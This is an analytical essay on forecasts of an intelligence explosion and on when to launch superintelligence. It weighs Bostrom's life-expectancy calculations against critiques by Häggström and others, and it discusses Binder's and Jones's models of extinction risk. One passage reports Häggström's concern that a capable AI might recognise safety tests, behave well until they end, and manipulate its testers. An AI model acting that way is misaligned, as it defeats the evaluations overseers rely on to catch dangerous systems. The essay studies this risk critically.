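### The record of forecasts

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether automating research would cause an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes surveys that asked about the argument that, once AI did nearly all R&D, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Since 2016, the typical respondent has given this argument a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly correct.

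Forecasts of AGI also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and "superforecasters," who have strong records of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster date was 2047.

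These dates are a poor guide to when an intelligence explosion might begin, because AI could become an excellent AI researcher while still a mediocre lawyer or therapist. AI companies also know more about automating their own work than about automating other people's.

AI was already progressing faster than the panel's short-term forecasts implied. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed three weeks later.

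This was part of a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

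Repeated forecasts that AI milestones would come later than they did are a reason to take early dates seriously, but they don't show that the next forecast will also be too late, especially for a milestone that may require overcoming obstacles AI has not yet met. Yudkowsky's hope for a self-improving AI by 2010 was too early. A singularity therefore looks possible soon enough to matter to people now alive, but far from certain.

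### Whether, when and how well

People can't choose the value of *r* or how much computing an experiment needs, so effort can't bring about an explosion if these make one impossible. If they allow one, people could still prevent it with the kinds of restrictions Ord lists, such as speed limits on capability, compulsory pauses or bans on particular methods. Supporters have much less influence over whether it happens. When only a few volunteers were working on a seed AI, one more might have decided whether anyone made a serious attempt. Now that several rich companies are trying, one more supporter changes little.

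Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is already under way, so people should debate how it will occur. Automation probably is under way, but an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow down even in a fully automated laboratory.

Effort can more easily change when an explosion happens, particularly effort made before it starts. In the table's fast case, a discovery that made the first doubling unnecessary would bring everything after it forward by 4.5 months, while one that made the ninth unnecessary would save 16 days.

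Most of the time for preparation and careful decisions also comes early, because the first three doublings take more than ten months and the last three about nine weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem of having less time to decide by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

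Even if nobody can change whether an intelligence explosion happens, preparing for it could greatly improve how it goes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply among democratic countries, so that no single group can easily seize control. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and governments to develop ways of pausing that research in an emergency.

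But a reason to make a singularity go better is not a reason to make it come sooner. Hastening it can even make the outcome worse. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. Ord expects AI's self-improvement to speed up the growth of AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, public debate or society's ability to respond.

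People who favor faster AI development can reply that better AI would also do better safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide some support. They had Claude Sonnet 5 devise safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. If weaker systems can make stronger ones safer, progress in AI could help solve the problems it creates.

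However, this experiment used existing models, and a company can assign its current models to safety research without training the next ones any sooner. The method worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure, but some of the hardest problems in alignment, such as supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors, have no reliable score. Agents have done worst at research of that kind. Faster progress could therefore produce more powerful systems before researchers are able to control them.

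Supporters of hastening a singularity need a reason why reaching it sooner would itself be better. The most obvious is that people are now dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

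## How much risk of death could the benefits justify for people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and aging. If a superintelligence could save them, more people would die with each day of delay, so even a dangerous attempt to build one might be justified. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how dangerous the attempt could be before people alive today would be better off without it. His answer shocked some of his admirers because he had spent more than two decades warning about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

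The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

### The surgery analogy

Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but nobody is safe now. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since old age will kill nearly everyone now alive within a few decades.

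He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many years of better health. The patient also has to decide whether to wait, since a more skillful surgeon may become available.

Refusing to pursue a singularity does have a downside, as the surgery analogy implies, but the analogy leaves out three differences. A heart patient with months to live has little to lose, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left and a healthy child has more. A surgeon can tell the patient how many earlier patients died, but there is no such record for a singularity because nobody has created one before. And when a patient dies in surgery, the patient's children go on living, whereas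 a failed singularity could kill them too. Bostrom's calculations account for the first difference but not the other two.

### The simplest model

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. Suppose also that superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

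Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − *x* must be more than about 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, the average is still 140 years, though nine times out of ten everyone would die on the day of the launch.

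The general version of the rule is that launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the hazard rate before superintelligence, meaning a person's chance of dying in a given year, and *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after. If the hazard rate never changes, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate, so an average of 40 years means *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and an average of 1,400 years means *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If quality of life is the same before and after the launch, the formula gives 97% again.

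Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. He adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But the model assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might still fail to cure aging, or its owners might keep the cure for themselves.

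Bostrom's model can be extended to a case he doesn't calculate, in which success brings the long lives only one time in ten. If life expectancy otherwise stays at 40 years, survivors of the launch can expect an average of 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. The average is the same if the cure certainly works but only one person in ten receives it, although the other nine would have taken the same risk without benefiting. If the chance of long lives is one in a hundred, the threshold falls to about 25%, and at one in a thousand it falls to about 3%.

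### How long to wait

The simplest model includes only two choices, launching the AI now or never. People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, just as a patient might put off an operation until surgeons improve. Waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but people keep dying in the meantime.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. After one year it is 45%, so the chance of surviving the launch has risen by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also causes a loss of about 1.25 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Later years bring smaller gains, because a tenth of a smaller risk is less. Once the risk is down to about 19%, the gain from waiting another year would only equal the loss. In this example,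 people alive today maximize their life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years, when there is still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. For a reduction of 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. If the risk is already below that level, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

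| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

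In the model, launching early is best when safety research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. When progress is slow, waiting mostly means that more people die before the launch, while fast progress makes a short wait sufficient. The table shows that if safety research is making no progress, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 80%.

### Impatience and the value of very long lives

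So far, a year of life in the thirty-first century has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now is worth about half as much as one today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. (The paper doesn't print this threshold, but it follows from the equations.)

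Bostrom next assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which raises the threshold to 72%. Making life a thousand times better would change the best launch date surprisingly little, because people would then care mainly about living to see it. They would still wait if another year of safety research improved their chance of surviving the launch by enough to outweigh the risk of dying that year and their preference for having the benefits sooner.

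An extra decade may also be worth less to someone who already has a thousand years than to someone who has thirty. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, although on average they would lose no years. To represent this reluctance, Bostrom raises a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, which is within the range health economists have estimated. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would take the bet only if the chance of death was below about 40%. This adjustment lowers the threshold for launching to 61%.

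The next table adds these changes one at a time. The delays assume that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Best delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
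| With life also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With extra years also worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety research is progressing well, but much less so when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. A 3% discount rate raises the best delay to 29 years, making life twice as good brings it back to zero, and making extra years worth less raises it to 4.4 years. The answer therefore depends heavily on value judgments that experiments can't settle.

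Doubts about the cure also matter more once people discount the future. If success has only a one in ten chance of bringing the long lives, the highest risk of death the benefits could justify is about 7% when people discount at 3%, compared with 77% when they don't discount. If the long lives were also twice as good, the 7% would rise to about 20%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until AGI exists. The second is a deliberate pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with the research.

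In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now, and safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months and slowly afterward, so the best pause is about 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it starts at 80%. For starting risks of 20%, 50% and 80%, the chance that everyone dies is still about 10%, 26% and 32%, respectively, at the end of the pause.

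In another scenario, AGI is five years away, and until it arrives, safety research reduces the risk by only 5% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately if possible and then pause for 16 months, because safety research achieves more in those months with the real system than in the five years before it. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But the advice to hurry applies only if the initial risk isn't very high. If it starts at 80%, the best plan is to use all five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

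The strategy also depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom's rates for it are assumptions. Automated researchers have succeeded on small AI models, which is some reason to expect AGI to help with safety. But they had scores to work toward, and nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence will remain loyal.

Bostrom adds safety tests to his most elaborate model. A system that would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* fails each test with the same probability *r*, and the developer decides after each result whether to launch or keep working. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but a single pass does little to distinguish between similar risks. If a developer initially thinks a system is equally likely to have a 1% or a 95% risk, one pass makes the 1% risk about 20 times as likely as the 95% risk. If the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, one pass only changes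 the odds from 50–50 to 53–47.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, points out that a sufficiently capable AI system might recognize a safety test and behave well until it was over. He adds that employees have to run a system inside the company to test it. A system that is good at manipulating people could start with the testers. If he is right, some of the danger comes during the pause that is supposed to make the launch safe.

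A company might also be unable to pause for long enough. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, while the pauses in his examples often last more than a year. Pausing that long would require cooperation between companies or government action, and he lists many ways this could go wrong.

The best delay also depends on how fast people are dying. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI would more likely be a rise than a fall, since AI could quickly make new weapons available while new drugs would still need long trials. But effective treatments for aging would make waiting much less dangerous. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with no more risk of death than they now face in about ten years.

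Bostrom never estimates how likely we are to get life-extending treatments without a singularity, which leaves a large gap in the argument for haste. Amodei expects AI at the level of the best human scientists to double the human lifespan, without anything he would call a singularity. Suppose weaker AI or ordinary medicine gave people an average of 200 more years. If safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year and future years were not discounted, then under Bostrom's formula people should wait until the risk fell to about 4%, instead of 19%. With discounting the difference is smaller, because impatience is still a reason to hurry even when few people are dying.

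### Priority for the worst off

An average hides serious conflicts of interest between people with different life expectancies. A person with ten years left can't wait for safety research as long as a person with sixty. If the risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future, then under the formula the first person does best if the launch happens once the risk is down to 48%, and the second if it is delayed until the risk is 13%.

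Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He notes that the poor have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

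Giving priority to the badly off strengthens the argument for haste if they are the people with few years left, but weakens it if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, since children would then come first. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim to the drug, despite having lived fewer years.

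If people have had a full life by about 70 and further years add little, a much later launch would be better, because the young could lose their chance of a full life while the old would gain little from success. Bostrom replies that life seems complete by then mainly because old age now brings pain, weakness and loneliness, which superintelligence would supposedly remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or older, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

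The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it fits less well with the rest of his case. If excellent health made a year of life twice as good, a patient should be willing to give up six months of that year for it. People who won't give up even two months of a year in poor health to spend the other ten in excellent health may not want to stake all their remaining years on a launch.

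The argument from priority for the worst off also depends on the worst off receiving the cure. If treatments for aging reached poor countries as slowly as many earlier medicines have, the poor would face the same risk as everyone else but receive the benefit last.

### Do people value their lives this way?

*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to the paper, argues that most people don't want what the model maximizes. He guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks it would be a form of paternalism to insist that they are confused about their own interests and launch the AI for their sake anyway.

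He offers no survey, and people may answer differently when death is close. Patients with fatal illnesses do accept dangerous operations, but their choices aren't enough to support the model, because its thresholds apply to everyone, including people who don't especially want to live for centuries.

People also care about more than how long they themselves live. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would rather delay the launch for the sake of a grandchild with many years ahead. He replies that grandchildren also love their grandparents and may want an earlier launch for their sake, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This reply works for affection between people now alive, but many people also want humanity to continue after them. Someone who dies during a delay can still leave behind a family, a language and a country, but a failed launch would end all of these.

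Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching in 8 months maximizes life expectancy, though the risk is still about 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years to make extinction less likely, they could wait nearly 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait, but the risk to humanity would fall by two-thirds.

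Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethical view and is therefore worth working out separately, a common method in philosophy. He also argues that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. That is true, but governments also store nuclear waste safely to protect people who won't be born for centuries, and few politicians would be indifferent to human extinction even if the last generation lived happily.

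Bostrom's formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die, because both leave the same average number of years. A footnote in the paper allows *x* to stand for the expected share of the population killed. In the harshest criticism of the formula, critics therefore imagine a ruler who kills 7.8 billion people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would call an atrocity. The gamble is arguably even worse, since the ruler would at least leave survivors to continue the human race.

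Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also create drastic inequality between survivors and victims, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

This answer defends the arithmetic but makes it much less important in practice. In the refined models too, the best launch time can involve enormous expected losses. With all the changes in the second table above, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk is about 21%. That amounts to more than 1.6 billion expected deaths. If the models don't show that such a risk is acceptable, a government needs some other reason to accept it.

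Bostrom is less careful on this point in the paper than in his replies. He states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also presents surgery as the right analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom deny making a recommendation that many readers will take from the paper, and he worries that Amodei might be one of those readers. He also objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent.

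### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström had offered a very different analogy in 2025. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when a drawbridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint when releasing a dangerous new system, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the people at risk have not been asked, unlike the taxi passengers.

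The taxi analogy leaves out what Bostrom thinks matters most, because its passengers are healthy and would save only five minutes. If one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital was across the bridge, a 1% risk might be sensible. It would still matter how soon the bridge would close again, and the other passengers might reasonably refuse. Bostrom and Häggström therefore disagree partly about how close to death people already are, and partly about whether those closest to death may accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

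Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since everyone takes small risks. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a lot for a single product. He hesitates to forbid such a risk on this basis alone, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. That difficulty doesn't arise with the risks AI researchers discuss, such as 10%, because they aren't tiny.

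Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who coined it in 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk a person would accept before wanting to halt AI development.

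Aaronson's 2% and Bostrom's 97% answer different questions. Aaronson asked what knowledge is worth, and Bostrom asked what maximizes the average number of years people live. A person could accept a 2% risk for knowledge and a somewhat higher one for a cure for aging. But the gap shows how far the risk an optimistic scientist would accept can fall below the risk Bostrom's calculation would justify.

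A risk limit that sounds strict for one system can be very loose for a whole industry. If each of 35 releases carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk at 2% would require limiting each release to about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. If the only danger were a flaw that all the systems shared and that would appear at the first release, surviving that release would rule it out, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But each new system is more capable than the last, so it could cause disasters that earlier ones could not. Bostrom avoids this problem by modeling the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds. If companies instead release dozens of dangerous systems before one cures aging, people take the risk many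 times for a single benefit.

### What the risk estimates are worth

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might "kill us all" before the decade is over (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He personally estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He considers the risk from existing models low and worries about AI that improves itself (ZMINA, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*, 2026).

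Other well-known estimates are similar or higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence using methods anything like today's.

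Hubinger's number covers extinction within ten years, while Amodei's covers any very bad outcome, with no date given. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He says that most people could then die.

There is little evidence for any exact estimate of the risk of death from superintelligence. A heart surgeon can base an estimate on thousands of earlier operations, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Researchers can observe how present systems misbehave and argue about how more capable ones would, but they have no accepted method for turning those observations into a percentage. According to Axios, an estimate of 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The estimates don't establish whether the true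 risk is 5% or 50%, but they are evidence that informed people, including some with a financial interest in building AI, take the danger seriously.

These figures also don't fit directly into Bostrom's models, which use the risk of launching superintelligence immediately. Hubinger's 10% is for the next decade as it will probably unfold, including the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time or that researchers learn to control it first. Since Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, the risk from an immediate launch would presumably be much higher than 10%. The difference matters because, if safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero at a starting risk of 10% and almost 14 years at 80%.

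Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable. A 10% risk is far below the 97% limit in the simplest model, but above the 7% limit that applies if people discount the future and success brings long lives only one time in ten. The risk that existing people could reasonably accept depends on how likely the cure is, who would get it, how soon other medicine might provide it and how much people care about what comes after them. When a patient is considering a treatment, a doctor can answer some of these questions and the patient can answer the rest. Häggström wants AI developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and none has done so for superintelligence.

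## Does counting future generations favor haste or delay?

Bostrom's 2026 calculations leave out everyone not yet born. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist later, depending on what people do now. If humanity survives, they could vastly outnumber the 8 billion people alive today, so including them could easily change the answer. More than two decades earlier, Bostrom had considered what follows from counting them.

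### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10 trillion stars, and nearly all their energy goes to waste. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it then loses about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion every second. Computers running simulated human minds could support far more people with the same energy, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

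Although a one-second delay is, by this reckoning, worse than any disaster in history, Bostrom concludes that people who count future lives should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a century's delay wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth "a delay of over 10 million years." If the future could last a billion years, one more percentage point of probability of survival is worth 1% of that, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion.

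This exchange rate assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the current risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, let alone 10 million. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, so waiting for safer AI means living with those dangers for longer.

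### How long to wait

A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarizes in his 2026 paper, weighs the annual background risk of extinction without superintelligence against the one-time risk of launching it. The model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone and that a successful one ends the background risk. The only objective is to maximize humanity's chance of reaching a safe future.

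Let *h* be the background risk per year, *p* the risk of the launch, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces *p*. If people launch after *t* years, the chance that humanity lasts that long and also survives the launch is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of *k* × *p* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which costs *h* × (1 − *p*) a year, because a catastrophe during the wait matters here only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the cost, so the best time to launch is when *kp* = *h*(1 − *p*), or

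*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*k*.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Then *h*/*k*, the background risk divided by the rate of decline, is 0.02, and people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 2%, which takes about 46 years. Some other catastrophe has a 4.5% chance of ending humanity during the wait, but the overall chance of survival rises from 80% to about 94%.

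The next table changes only *h*. Its first row uses an estimate, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids is less than 1 in 870,000.

| Danger during the wait | Yearly risk | Launch when the risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.002% | 181 years |
| Extinction, at Stern's figure | 0.1% | 2% | 46 years |
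| Extinction, at ten times Stern's figure | 1% | 17% | 3.6 years |
| Death of an average living person | 2.5% | 33% | None |

The last row replaces humanity's risk of extinction with one person's risk of death, and ignores the value of the years that person lives before the launch. The launch risk of 20% is already below the 33% threshold, so the rule says to launch now. (Bostrom's formula from 2026, which does count those years, gives a threshold of 32%.)

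The danger of the AI and the speed of safety research are the same in every row. The choice between waiting 46 years and launching today depends on whether the goal is to prevent the end of humanity or the deaths of people now alive. Much of the dispute about timing is therefore about whose losses count. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, while one who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first.

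On an impersonal view, the best time to launch still depends on the background risk and how quickly safety research progresses. If safety research is making no progress, people should launch immediately, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, but here the reason is that a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, launching now is best for future generations only if the background risk is above 1.25% a year, which implies at least a 71% chance of extinction within a century from causes other than the launch.

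The optimal wait in the model may also be too short, because the model includes no way to reduce the background risk except superintelligence. Arms-control treaties and better vaccines could also reduce it. For people who care about the long-term future, the launch risk must also include permanent losses short of extinction, such as a lasting dictatorship or the flawed utopias MacAskill describes. Technical safety research might do little to prevent such losses.

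### What economists add

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones considers how much risk of human extinction faster economic growth can justify. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. At a 2% risk the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should shut it down immediately.

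As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so even at a 1% risk of extinction a year, they should eventually stop taking the risk. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years. If they survived, they would then be consuming 55 times as much, but the chance of extinction over that period would have been one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. Under that assumption, consumption can improve a life only so much, so even a singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 7%.

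Longer lives make a much larger difference. The next table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be acceptable in Jones's model for such a singularity.

| | Death rates stay the same | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight on the future | 7% | 30% |
| Much more weight on the future | 3% | 91% |

If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight makes people more cautious, because extinction would be a greater loss. But if AI also halves death rates, the same weight makes people far more willing to risk extinction, because every later generation would live longer too.

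The 91% applies to a choice between using AI now and never using it, so it need not contradict Binder's rule. If people could use a safer AI 46 years later, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety can still improve. The 91% also depends on the birth rate staying the same when people live longer, which makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

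### Can growth make humanity safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, has a different argument for speed. In 2020, he suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils," when people can build weapons that might destroy them but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He argued that faster growth would increase the danger at first but improve humanity's chances of survival in the long run.

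He and the economist Philip Trammell later developed the argument in two parts. First, if each level of technology carries some danger per year, moving through the dangerous levels faster means fewer years of exposure. Returning the world to 1924 might make it safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth leads them to regulate dangerous technologies strictly sooner.

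In their own example, they assume a current risk of 0.1% a year, which rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Moving all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the example of Binder's rule, delaying the launch by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 7 points. Both results depend on assumed numbers, but they suggest that the benefits of general progress are a weak reason to rush a launch with a risk of around 20%.

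Much of the danger of superintelligence also comes from creating it, and creating it sooner doesn't by itself reduce that danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress has no clear effect on risks of this kind. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, the total risk stays the same, but if running many at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress can increase the total.

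Their argument for growth also assumes that all technologies advance together. They give an example in which a dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A race to build superintelligence could look like this if safety research fell behind.

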